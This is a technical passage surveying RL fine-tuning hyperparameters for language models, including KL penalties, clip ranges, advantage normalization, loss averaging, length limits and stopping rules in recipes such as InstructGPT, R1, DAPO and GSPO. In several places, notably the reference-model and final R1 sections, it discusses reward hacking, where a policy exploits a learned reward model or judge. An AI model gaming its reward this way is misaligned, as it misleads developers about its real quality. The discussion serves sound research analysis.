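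$$A-\beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)$$

The bracket is never greater than 1, so the penalty can't push a token down with a weight of more than β, however much more probable the token is under the policy than under the reference model. DeepSeekMath's usual β of 0.04 is small next to an advantage of around 1. In this example, InstructGPT's coefficient is half as large as DeepSeekMath's but can have a much greater effect.

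The starting model also affects how far the policy moves at a given β. Ai2 trained on school arithmetic from two checkpoints, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with preference training as well. At the same β, both reached the same training reward, but the weaker checkpoint, with only supervised fine-tuning, moved further from its reference model because it had more to learn.

### R1's moving reference model

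By the calculation above, R1's β of 0.001 is very weak. If a token has become more probable than it was under the reference model, the penalty pushes it down with a weight of at most 0.001, a thousandth of a typical advantage. If a token has become a thousand times less probable and the policy samples it, the penalty pushes it back up with a weight of about 1, but the policy rarely samples such tokens. The penalty can still add up over many updates, because advantages within a group cancel out while the penalty keeps pulling toward the reference model.

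DeepSeek weakened the restraint further by replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates (25 rollouts, or 12,800 questions), which divides R1-Zero's 10,400 updates into 26 intervals. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero because the two models are then identical, and the penalty grows again as the policy moves away. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves within an interval but sets no fixed limit on its total distance from the base model.

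DeepSeek did this because a reasoning model can diverge far from its starting point over a long run of thousands of updates, and it wanted to balance exploration against stability. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent while its responses grew much longer. A fixed reference would have continually penalized it for moving away from a base model that didn't reason in this way.

A standard result makes the effect of replacement more precise. If training maximizes reward $r$ minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

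$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Making $\pi_1$ the new reference and training to the optimum again multiplies by the same factor, which gives

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\propto \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,2r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A coefficient of β/2 with the original reference would have produced the same policy. After $i$ intervals, the equivalent coefficient is β/i, which would be about 0.00004 for R1-Zero's 26 intervals. This figure illustrates only the direction of the effect, because the policy almost certainly didn't reach the optimum within each interval and GRPO's normalized rewards don't fit the formula exactly.

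Replacing the reference model and lowering β have different effects in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/i to a replaced reference with a constant β. The two have the same optimum in theory, but replacement worked better. The researchers attribute this to a recent reference keeping the policy near the region where the reward model has been reliable so far, which a weak penalty toward a distant reference doesn't do.

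The interval between replacements also matters. In the same paper, a 1B model learning to summarize text achieved a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence when the interval was longer. Those runs used a learned reward model and lasted 1,500 steps in total, so they don't show whether 400 updates was a good interval for R1-Zero.

Replacing the reference model is risky when the policy can exploit the reward, because the new reference model keeps whatever the policy has already learned, including unwanted behavior. In R1's second stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates. If it kept the same replacement schedule, it last replaced the reference model at update 1,600, after 300 updates with those rewards. From then on, the KL penalty would have held the policy close to a model that might already have learned to exploit them. Keeping this phase short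 probably protected against exploitation better than the penalty did.

Other developers replace the reference less often. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference in the first iteration of training and the previous iteration's checkpoint after that. Anthropic also trained in rounds, collecting new comparisons each time, but it trained a new policy in every round instead of continuing with the old one.

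### DAPO's removal of the penalty

DAPO starts from the same observation as DeepSeek but concludes that the KL penalty is unnecessary and removes it. It argues that ordinary RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving far from the initial model, whereas a model learning to reason at length can diverge significantly from its starting point. Removing the penalty also means that a reference model no longer has to be kept in memory and run on every response.

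The argument is a good reason not to use a fixed reference, but it doesn't show that a policy needs no restraint. DeepSeek's moving reference would also have addressed the objection. The team's experiments don't show whether restraint is needed either, because they don't test removing the KL term separately.

The case for removing the KL penalty is stronger in DAPO because it checks answers by rule, and the penalty helps stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward model. But even with rule-based rewards, Ai2's average scores generally fell as it weakened the penalty. DAPO trained and tested its policy on mathematics, so its results wouldn't show a loss of other abilities. The policy also started as a base model and didn't have to remain a good assistant, so removing the penalty carried less risk than it would have for Ai2's policy.

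Hu and colleagues also trained Open-Reasoner-Zero without a KL penalty. DeepSeek kept a penalty for both R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero started from a base model and had rule-based rewards, much like the other two, so preserving a finished assistant can't be DeepSeek's only reason for the penalty. Its stated concern was stability over a long run. Later work has used both options. For example, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues ran GRPO without a penalty in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), while *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a case in which removing the penalty made training fail.

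In that case, GRPO used a β of 0.04 and a reward given only at the end of each attempt. Without the KL penalty, the error rose during training instead of falling. The models were trained from scratch with no separate reference model, so the penalty measured their distance from the version that had generated the current data. It therefore limited each round of updates, much like the clip range. This limit mattered because the program reused each batch several times. The experiment shows that GRPO can need such a limit, but it doesn't test whether a reasoning model needs to stay close to its original weights. The same researchers used a coefficient of 0.001, which is also DeepSeek's value, for a language model learning school arithmetic.

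## Clip ranges, advantage estimates and loss averaging

The clip range ε limits how far a policy moves from the version that generated the current rollout batch, whereas the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model. The recipes with preference rewards that state an ε all use 0.2, while the values in the 2025 reasoning recipes range from 0.0003 to 10.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The table includes both sets of values. A dash means the recipe's main list of settings has no value for that entry.

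| Recipe | ε | γ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.2 | 1 | – |
| Anthropic's assistant | 0.2 | 1 | – |
| Llama 2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| AlpacaFarm | – | 1 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| R1-Zero | – | No critic | No critic |
| R1's first stage | 10 | No critic | No critic |
| DAPO | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | No critic | No critic |
| GRPO baseline of Zheng and colleagues | 0.2 below, 0.27 above | No critic | No critic |
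| GSPO | 0.0003 below, 0.0004 above | No critic | No critic |

When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, they compared clip ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on simulated robots, and 0.2 scored highest. In 2025, *DAPO* called 0.2 "the default value of most algorithms". Some smaller studies use other values. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), an inexpensive testbed in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, uses 0.15. It also limits how far the critic's estimates can move in an update, with a clip range of 10, but this limit would almost never apply because the puzzle's rewards run from 0 to 1.

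### DAPO's asymmetric range

DAPO separates the two limits because the upper one restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. With an ε of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 has a cap of 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a cap of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The table shows how the cap for the rarer token depends on ε, and how many rollouts that token would take to reach a probability of 0.5 if it rose exactly to its cap each time.

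| Upper ε | Cap for a token at 0.01 | Rollouts to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 22 |
| 0.28, as in DAPO | 0.0128 | 16 |
| 10, as in R1, if applied to single tokens | 0.11 | 2 |

DAPO raised the upper clip limit to 0.28 after early runs in which the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, fell quickly and some groups contained nearly identical responses. Tokens that hit the original limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggests that clipping was keeping unlikely tokens from becoming more probable. With the higher limit, entropy stayed higher and the AIME score rose by two points.

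The team kept the lower limit at 0.2, reasoning that a wider range would let training push unlikely tokens to a probability of zero and so shrink the set of responses the policy could produce.

A symmetric ε also allows larger decreases than increases, because changes in probability multiply. If a token's probability rises to the limit of 1.2 times its previous value in one rollout and falls to the limit of 0.8 times in the next, it ends at 96 percent of where it started. With DAPO's higher upper limit it ends at 102 percent, so the two directions roughly balance.

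Zheng and colleagues used clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.27 for their GRPO baseline, almost the same as DAPO's, and say they tuned them carefully. They published four months after DAPO, so they may have started their search from its values.

### R1's clip range of 10

R1 sets ε to 10, which puts the limits on the probability ratio at 1 − 10 = −9 and 1 + 10 = 11. A ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that a lower limit has no effect when the advantage is positive. It only keeps the policy from lowering the probability of tokens with negative advantages too far, and R1 trains without that protection.

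Removing the lower clip limit matters less than it sounds. The gradient of the unclipped term is proportional to the probability ratio, so once a token has dropped to a tenth of its old probability, further updates push it down with only a tenth of the original weight. R1's training worked without a lower limit, and DAPO reports no run that tests its warning about widening the lower clip range.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the clip range as crucial. A low value can cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, and a high value can make training unstable. The paper gives this warning without reporting scores for other values.

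The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* suggests why a value as high as 10 could make sense. It uses the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the token ratios, while DAPO's formula uses each token's ratio separately. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.2 percent more probable, each token's ratio is 1.002, well below a limit of 1.2, but the whole response becomes 7.4 times as probable. An ε of 0.2 would therefore clip a 1,000-token whole-response ratio after an average rise of 0.018 percent per token, while an ε of 10 would allow a rise of 0.24 percent.

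R1's clip value of 10 is fairly tight if it limits whole responses, but so loose that it would rarely matter if it limits single tokens. DeepSeek's original GRPO formula applied the limit to single tokens, and the R1 paper doesn't explain the change to whole responses, so R1's 10 and DAPO's 0.28 may not measure the same thing.

### GSPO's much smaller range

GSPO also compares whole responses, but it corrects for their length. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the ratio is

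$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/n}$$

This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Increases and decreases largely cancel over thousands of tokens, so the mean stays very close to 1 and the clip range has to be very small to have much effect. Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. They take the mean because otherwise changes in a few tokens could move the ratio dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clip ranges. R1's formula, taken literally, has both problems.

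GSPO's upper ε of 0.0004 and R1's ε of 10 set nearly the same limit for responses of about 6,000 tokens, if R1's applies to the whole response. GSPO's limit grows with length. It lets a 1,000-token response become 1.5 times as probable, a 6,000-token response about 11 times and a 10,000-token response 55 times. R1's limit is 11 times at any length. R1's reasoning responses often run to thousands of tokens, so this match makes it more plausible that DeepSeek clipped whole responses, though it doesn't show what the code did.

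Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO and GRPO on a 30B Qwen3 model, splitting each batch of rollouts into four minibatches. GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, but learned more from the same compute. Adjusting the clip ranges didn't remove the difference in clipping. They attribute GRPO's weaker learning to its token ratios, which weight the gradient and are very noisy because each is based on a single sampled token.

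The noise is worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, the "experts", for each token. After a single update, about 10 percent of the experts the Qwen3 model used for the same response changed, so token ratios could jump even where the policy had learned little. GRPO converged properly only when the training program reused the original choice of experts. R1 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so if DeepSeek did clip individual tokens, this noise could explain why a low ε clipped so many of them.

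*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) later challenged part of this explanation. It trained a Qwen3 model of the same size with two versions of GSPO, one of which kept the clipping but dropped the ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from which responses it clips, and that the clip range matters more than the weighting.

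### Large ratios with negative advantages

If a token has a negative advantage but its probability has risen, standard clipping does not limit its weight, whatever the value of ε. The objective uses the unclipped term, so the weight grows with the ratio. This is normally useful because it corrects a move in the wrong direction, but an extreme ratio can produce a gradient large enough to severely damage the model.

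*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a 40B mixture-of-experts model, describes two ways to limit the weight of tokens with negative advantages. Dual-clip PPO caps the weight but needs another hyperparameter to set the cap. *Yuan3.0 Flash* instead uses the clipped ratio whenever the advantage is negative, which gave the lowest gradient norm of the three versions compared. With this method, however, a negative-advantage token whose ratio is already above the upper limit gets no correction from that update.

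### Discount factor and GAE λ

Every PPO recipe in the table that states a discount factor uses 1. Even a slightly lower value would penalize long responses. At 0.999, the return at the first token of a 1,000-token response would include only 37 percent of the reward given at the end.

Published recipes agree less on λ. In the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI reports applying no discount when estimating advantages but gives no λ. Ai2 used 0.95 for Tülu 3, while AlpacaFarm and Open-Reasoner-Zero used 1. *ChatR1* (2025), which trained a model to search for information during a conversation, set both γ and λ to 1, citing an earlier study for the choice.

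DeepSeek tested the effect of λ in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, by comparing PPO with GRPO on the MATH problems. The policy was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16B model that activates 2.4B parameters per token. With λ at 0.95, which DeepSeek calls the default in most open-source PPO implementations, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. Raising λ to 1.0 brought PPO close to GRPO. DeepSeek shows the results as curves and doesn't state the size of either gap.

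One possible explanation is that GAE with a λ of 0.95 gives the score little weight in the advantages of early tokens. The error at the final token, which includes the score, has a weight of about 50 percent in the advantage of a token 14 positions earlier and 0.6 percent in that of a token 100 positions earlier. For most of a long response, the advantage consists almost entirely of changes in the critic's forecast over the next few dozen tokens, so if the critic forecasts badly, training reinforces tokens more or less at random.

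With λ at 1 and no discount, PPO's advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, so every token in a response gets credit for the actual result, regardless of the critic's predictions for later tokens. GRPO's advantage has the same form before normalization, with the group's average reward in place of $V(s_t)$. With these settings, the two algorithms differ mainly in their baseline, so their similar performance isn't surprising.

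DeepSeek concludes that GRPO is more practical than PPO, because PPO needs a second large network and extra tuning. PPO needs the second network at any λ, but the tuning argument is weaker, since a team that starts from λ = 1 avoids the problem DeepSeek found. *ChatR1* chose PPO over GRPO because earlier work had found PPO more stable.

The experiment covers one model and one task, so it doesn't show that a λ of 0.95 is always a bad choice. Ai2's 8B model improved at mathematics with that value. Many of its training problems were school arithmetic, which needs only short solutions, so the score had to propagate back through fewer tokens. A good critic can also make a lower λ worthwhile by estimating which parts of a response raised or lowered the chance of success.

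### How recipes start the critic

The critic's accuracy early in a run depends partly on its starting weights. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's critic from the reward model, which could already score a finished response, so the critic only had to learn to predict that score from an unfinished one.

Ai2 also started Tülu 3's critic from a reward model's weights, although a rule supplied the reward in the final runs. The reward model was a looser match for the critic's task there, because it had learned to score general preferences on an arbitrary scale, while the critic had to predict whether an answer would earn 10 points or none. The weights could still help, since training a model to recognize good responses probably also teaches it something about correct ones. Open-Reasoner-Zero had no reward model and started its critic from the same base model as the policy, so the critic had no earlier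 training in predicting rewards.

A weak critic does more damage at a low λ, so its starting weights are relevant to DeepSeek's comparison. The supplement's account of that experiment doesn't describe how the critic was initialized. A better initialization might have narrowed the gap at λ = 0.95.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

PPO implementations often rescale advantages over a whole batch, which multiplies them all by the same factor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, so the factor differs between prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias. When nearly all the responses to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages. In a group of eight, the division triples the advantages if one response differs from the other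 seven and doubles them if the group is evenly split.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right", Liu et al.) computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. DAPO kept the division.

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both favor prompts of medium difficulty, Dr. GRPO more strongly, though the word "bias" may suggest that GRPO favors very easy or very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the step size on a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards in GRPO and to the square of that standard deviation in Dr. GRPO. Compared with a prompt the policy solves half the time, one it solves once in 16 attempts gets a step 48 percent as large in GRPO and 23 percent as large in Dr. GRPO.

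The same paper simulated training on 6,000 prompts with realistic difficulties and groups of eight responses. Prompts with success rates below 10 percent or above 90 percent received 17.0 percent of the total gradient in GRPO and 14.3 percent in Dr. GRPO. The difference is modest, and the simulation treated prompts as independent, whereas all prompts share the same weights in a language model.

For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to pursuing a different goal. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

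$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

Dr. GRPO increases the average of $p$, so a rise from 1 to 5 percent counts as much as one from 50 to 54 percent. GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so the first rise counts about three times as much as the second. A developer who cares about the average score on the training problems would choose Dr. GRPO, but one who wants progress on problems the policy almost never solves might reasonably prefer GRPO.

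*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) gives a different argument for dividing by the standard deviation. It treats the variance of a prompt's rewards as an estimate of curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The gradient changes more slowly when the policy nearly always succeeds or fails than when results are evenly split, so a larger step is safe. Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts the step size automatically. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division.

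Both sides agree that the division changes how much each prompt counts, so this reply doesn't refute Liu's team. They disagree about whether the change distorts the objective or is a useful way to set step sizes. The proof concerns speed, and the faster method can still be worth using if both methods end with similar policies.

### Averaging the loss by response or by token

A recipe also has to combine the loss terms for individual tokens into one loss. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so every response has equal weight. DAPO adds up the terms for all the tokens in a group and divides by the number of tokens, so every token has equal weight. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant, such as the maximum response length. The table shows the weight of each token when a group has two responses, of 100 and 900 tokens, and the constant is 1,000.

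| Method | Each token of the 100-token response | Each token of the 900-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.005 | 0.00056 |
| DAPO | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both remove the ninefold difference within the group, but they weight tokens differently between groups. If both responses were twice as long, DAPO would halve the weight of every token, while Dr. GRPO would leave it unchanged.

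Liu's team argues that averaging the loss by response creates a length bias, because each token in a longer response gets a weaker reward or penalty. This favors shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones, so a policy that often fails can drift toward longer wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument and adds some evidence from a fine-tuning method that also averages by response. Training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone.

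DAPO similarly found that averaging the loss by response penalized very long responses too weakly, although they often contained gibberish or repetition. The policy also learned too little from good long solutions. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point to the AIME score, but the paper reports more stable training and healthier growth in response length.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5B Qwen2.5 base model and questions from MATH. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter, without reducing reasoning performance. Dr. GRPO changes both the loss averaging and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison can't separate their effects, though the averaging is the more obvious cause of a change in length.

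The criticism applies beyond GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations, including those in TRL, verl and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all five divided the loss by response length. They write the PPO objective without that division, while DeepSeek's version includes it. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-length blocks and dividing by the length weights every token equally. Readers therefore can't tell how a recipe weights long responses just from knowing that it uses PPO, and its published formula may not match its code.

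GSPO keeps the division by length, because the exponent $1/n$ in its ratio carries over into the gradient. Zheng and colleagues justify this division as a way to reduce variance and use one clip range for all lengths. They don't discuss the length bias, but the argument from Liu's team would also apply to GSPO.

R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, and Liu's team suggests that length bias was part of the reason. Their analysis uses the GRPO formula that divides by length, but the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't. At the first update after a rollout, the gradient of a whole-response ratio is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, so long responses aren't scaled down. It is unclear whether DeepSeek trained with the formula it printed. If it did, this bias can't explain the growth. If it used the original token-level formula, the averaging may have caused some of the growth, and R1's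 clip range of 10 hardly limited the updates.

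## Sampling temperature, response length and stopping rules

A length limit affects response length more directly than loss averaging does. R1-Zero's limit doubled partway through the run. The table lists each recipe's length limit, rollout temperature and treatment of responses that reach the limit. It includes DeepSeek's own run on the 32B Qwen2.5 model, the result that the DAPO team set out to match. A dash means the recipe's description gives no value.

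| Recipe | Rollout temperature | Response limit, in tokens | Unfinished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues | 1 | 1,000 | – |
| Tülu 3, by Lambert and colleagues | 1 | 2,048; 1,024 for runs on school arithmetic alone | Reward of −10 |
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 | 32,768, then 65,536 from step 8,200 | – |
| R1's first stage | 1 | 32,768 | – |
| R1's second stage | 0.7 | – | – |
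| DeepSeek's 32B run | 1 | 32,768 | – |
| *DAPO* | – | 20,480 | Penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens |

### Rollout temperature

If the policy gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ draws it with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 is the natural default because the responses then come from exactly the distribution that training adjusts.

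DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 for R1's second stage because higher values made the text incoherent. This problem is especially likely in long responses. Suppose the policy puts 99.9 percent of its probability on a sensible token and 0.1 percent on a nonsensical one at every position. At a temperature of 1, a 5,000-token response would contain about five nonsensical tokens. At 0.7, the chance of a nonsensical token at each position drops to about 0.005 percent, and roughly three responses in four would contain none.

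*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't explain why the problem appeared in this stage when R1-Zero had trained at 1 throughout. The reason may be that R1's second stage began from a model that DeepSeek had just fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, while reinforcement learning at a temperature of 1 may itself teach a policy to write well at 1. OpenAI's experience fits this explanation. Ouyang and colleagues generated the sample outputs in their paper at a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT but 0.7 for GPT-3, which performed poorly at high temperatures.

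In GRPO, a lower sampling temperature makes the responses in a group more alike. With rule-based rewards, more groups are then all correct or all wrong, and these groups provide no training signal. A reward model still gives similar responses slightly different scores, but dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges those differences even when they are mostly noise.

Temperatures other than 1 can also cause a mismatch between sampling and training. If the program samples at 0.7 but computes the probabilities for the update at 1, the ratios in the objective don't describe how it drew the responses. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, ran GRPO with this mismatch on a 4B Qwen3 reasoning model. At a temperature of 1.2, the average reward peaked at 0.70, later fell from 0.57 to 0.20 within two steps, and ended at 0.09. At 0.6, it peaked at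 step 13 and then collapsed. A 1.5B model collapsed only at 0.6.

Each of these results comes from a single run. R1's second stage ran for 1,700 steps at a temperature of 0.7, so a lower temperature doesn't necessarily ruin training, although DeepSeek doesn't say whether its code corrected the probabilities for temperature. Anyone who copies this setting should check whether their training library makes that correction.

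The *DAPO* paper reports a sampling temperature only for evaluation, where it uses 1.0 with a top-p of 0.7. Evaluation settings are a poor guide to rollout settings. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1-Zero at a temperature of 1 but tested its models at 0.6. It avoided greedy decoding in testing because that led to more repetition and made scores vary widely between checkpoints.

### Length limits

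InstructGPT's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, held about 2,000 tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and limited responses to the other half. Customer requests and school arithmetic problems rarely need longer responses.

The length limit matters much more for a policy that is learning to reason at length. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, about four-fifths of the way through the run. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this caused a "significant jump" in both accuracy and response length at that step, but doesn't give the size of either jump.

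Doubling the limit probably had this effect because it let long responses finish and earn the reward. Under the first limit, a response that needed 40,000 tokens was cut off before its final answer and earned nothing for accuracy. If other responses in the group succeeded, GRPO then made the long response's tokens less probable, even if its reasoning was sound. This can matter even when the average response is far below the limit, because the hardest problems tend to need the most tokens. The length limit therefore affects what the policy learns as well as how much memory a run needs.

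DeepSeek has no comparison run that kept the old limit. Replacing the reference model does not explain the jump in accuracy, because DeepSeek did this every 400 steps and the nearest replacements were at steps 8,000 and 8,400, not at the jump. A change in how DeepSeek tested the model is harder to rule out. If the limit for the AIME tests rose along with the training limit, some of the jump came from letting the same policy finish its answers rather than from new learning.

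The change also complicates DeepSeek's account of how R1-Zero learned to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the growth in thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That may be true for most of the run, but doubling the limit was an external modification. DeepSeek also found that the word "wait", a sign that the model is reconsidering a step, became much more common after step 8,000. It presents this as a form of reflection that emerges at a particular stage of learning. But DeepSeek doubled the limit at almost the same time, and longer responses have room for more reconsideration.

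A higher response-length limit isn't always necessary. DAPO's 32B model scored 50 on AIME with a limit of 20,480 tokens, while DeepSeek's 32B run scored 47 with 32,768. But too low a limit can hurt performance. Fakoor and colleagues trained their 4B reasoning model with a limit of 1,024 tokens and tested it with 16,384, and every checkpoint scored below the starting model on all five mathematics benchmarks. The low limit had probably taught the model to keep its reasoning short, which lowered its scores when it was allowed longer responses.

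### Responses that reach the limit

A recipe also needs a score for responses cut off at the length limit. Lambert and colleagues gave them −10, a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 10, to train the policy to finish its responses. This penalty suits short tasks, where an unfinished response has usually gone wrong, but in long reasoning tasks it can penalize a good solution that needed more tokens.

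*DAPO* tests two alternatives. The first leaves truncated responses out of the loss, so that they are neither encouraged nor discouraged. This raised the AIME score from 30 to 36 and made training more stable. However, it gives the policy no reason to be brief. The second alternative adds a penalty that grows with length:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } n\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-n}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<n\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } n>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

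Here $n$ is the response length, $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. The paper calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length", so a reader could mistake it for $L_{\max}$, which would start the penalty at 12,288 tokens.

For an 18,432-token response, the penalty is (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. DAPO adds this to the reward for correctness, so a correct response of that length receives 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong one receives −1.5 instead of −1.

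The length penalty's effect on training depends on the other responses in the group, because DAPO normalizes rewards within each group. Suppose one correct response out of 16 has 18,432 tokens and the others are short enough to avoid the penalty.

| Correct responses in the group | Advantage of a short correct response | Advantage of the long correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | +1.06 | +0.54 |
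| 15 of 16 | +0.32 | −0.70 |

On the harder problem, training still encourages the long solution, but about half as strongly as a short one. On the easier problem, the long solution scores below the group's average, so training discourages it even though its answer is correct. The same formula therefore discourages length more strongly on problems that the policy can already solve briefly.

In DAPO, adding the length penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. The penalty was added on top of earlier changes, including one that ignores truncated responses. Of these two, the final list of settings includes only the penalty, so it is unclear whether the final run used both.

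### Dynamic sampling

As the policy improves, it solves more prompts on all 16 attempts. These prompts provide no signal, so a batch of fixed size contains fewer useful prompts and the gradient gets noisier.

*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which generates 16 responses to each prompt, discards the prompt if all of them are correct or all are wrong, and draws new prompts until 512 remain. The number of prompts needed depends on their difficulty. If the policy had a 99 percent chance of solving each prompt on any one attempt, only about 15 percent of the groups would contain a failure, and filling a batch would take about 3,450 prompts.

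DAPO's filter counts correct answers rather than comparing rewards, so it discards a group of 16 correct responses even if a length penalty makes their rewards differ. If it kept a group in which only one response was slightly too long, normalization would give that response an advantage of −3.9, however small the penalty.

DAPO loses no gradient by discarding groups with equal rewards, because it has no KL penalty. A prompt that the policy has mastered stays in the dataset, so DAPO trains on it again if the policy later starts to fail on it.

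Dynamic sampling raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the team's changes. It requires more generation, but total training time hardly changed because the policy needed fewer updates to reach the same score. Dynamic sampling and the two changes to the treatment of long responses account for 17 of the 20 points gained between the team's first GRPO run and its final result. The changes to the clip range and loss averaging account for the other three. The team added the changes in a fixed order, and another order might have split the gains differently, but the results suggest that someone reproducing a reasoning recipe should check dynamic sampling and the treatment of long responses early.

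### Choosing when to stop

A rising reward doesn't show that a run should continue, because the policy may be exploiting mistakes in a learned reward model. Rule-based rewards can be misleading too. *DAPO* reports that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems. It monitored validation accuracy and response length for signs that a run was deteriorating.

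At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT policies for a fixed number of episodes and used human ratings to choose among them. They had chosen among their supervised models by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. That score is much less trustworthy for a policy trained to maximize it, which makes the extra cost of human ratings easier to justify.

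Meta used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop its Llama 2 runs. This catches a policy that has overfit to its training prompts. It would be less effective against reward hacking if the training reward model also scored the held-out responses, because that reward model would make the same mistakes on them.

Lambert and colleagues at Ai2 chose checkpoints by benchmark, testing the 8B policy every 100 steps and the 70B policy every 40. For the 8B model, they kept the checkpoint with the best overall results on MATH and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on school arithmetic and 84.8 on IFEval, compared with 87.6 and 82.4 for the released model, but they tended to do worse on other tests. Picking the best of many checkpoints also tends to overstate its score on the benchmark used to pick it, because that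 score is partly luck. Ai2 kept a second set of benchmarks that it didn't look at during development, which gives a fairer measure.

The interval between tests matters when a run is unstable. In another experiment, Fakoor and colleagues generated responses at lower numerical precision than they used for training. GRPO's reward peaked at step 16, and by step 30 the 8B model did worse on all five benchmarks than it had before training. Testing only every 40 steps would have missed every good checkpoint.

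### R1's second stage

DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards for 1,300 steps. It added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, to limit reward hacking.

That phase was short relative to the available data. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 66,000 general prompts for helpfulness and 12,000 for safety. If the second stage kept the first stage's 32 questions per step, 400 steps would have covered at most 12,800 questions, including any reasoning problems in the mix, so the policy would have been trained on no more than a sixth of the general prompts.

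Scores on two tests of general helpfulness still rose over the second stage, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. These gains are weak evidence that the policy avoided reward hacking, because a language model judges both tests. DeepSeek had also trained its helpfulness reward model on judgments that DeepSeek-V3 made using ArenaHard's prompt format. A policy that learned to earn high scores from this reward model could score well on ArenaHard for the same reasons, whether or not people would prefer its answers.

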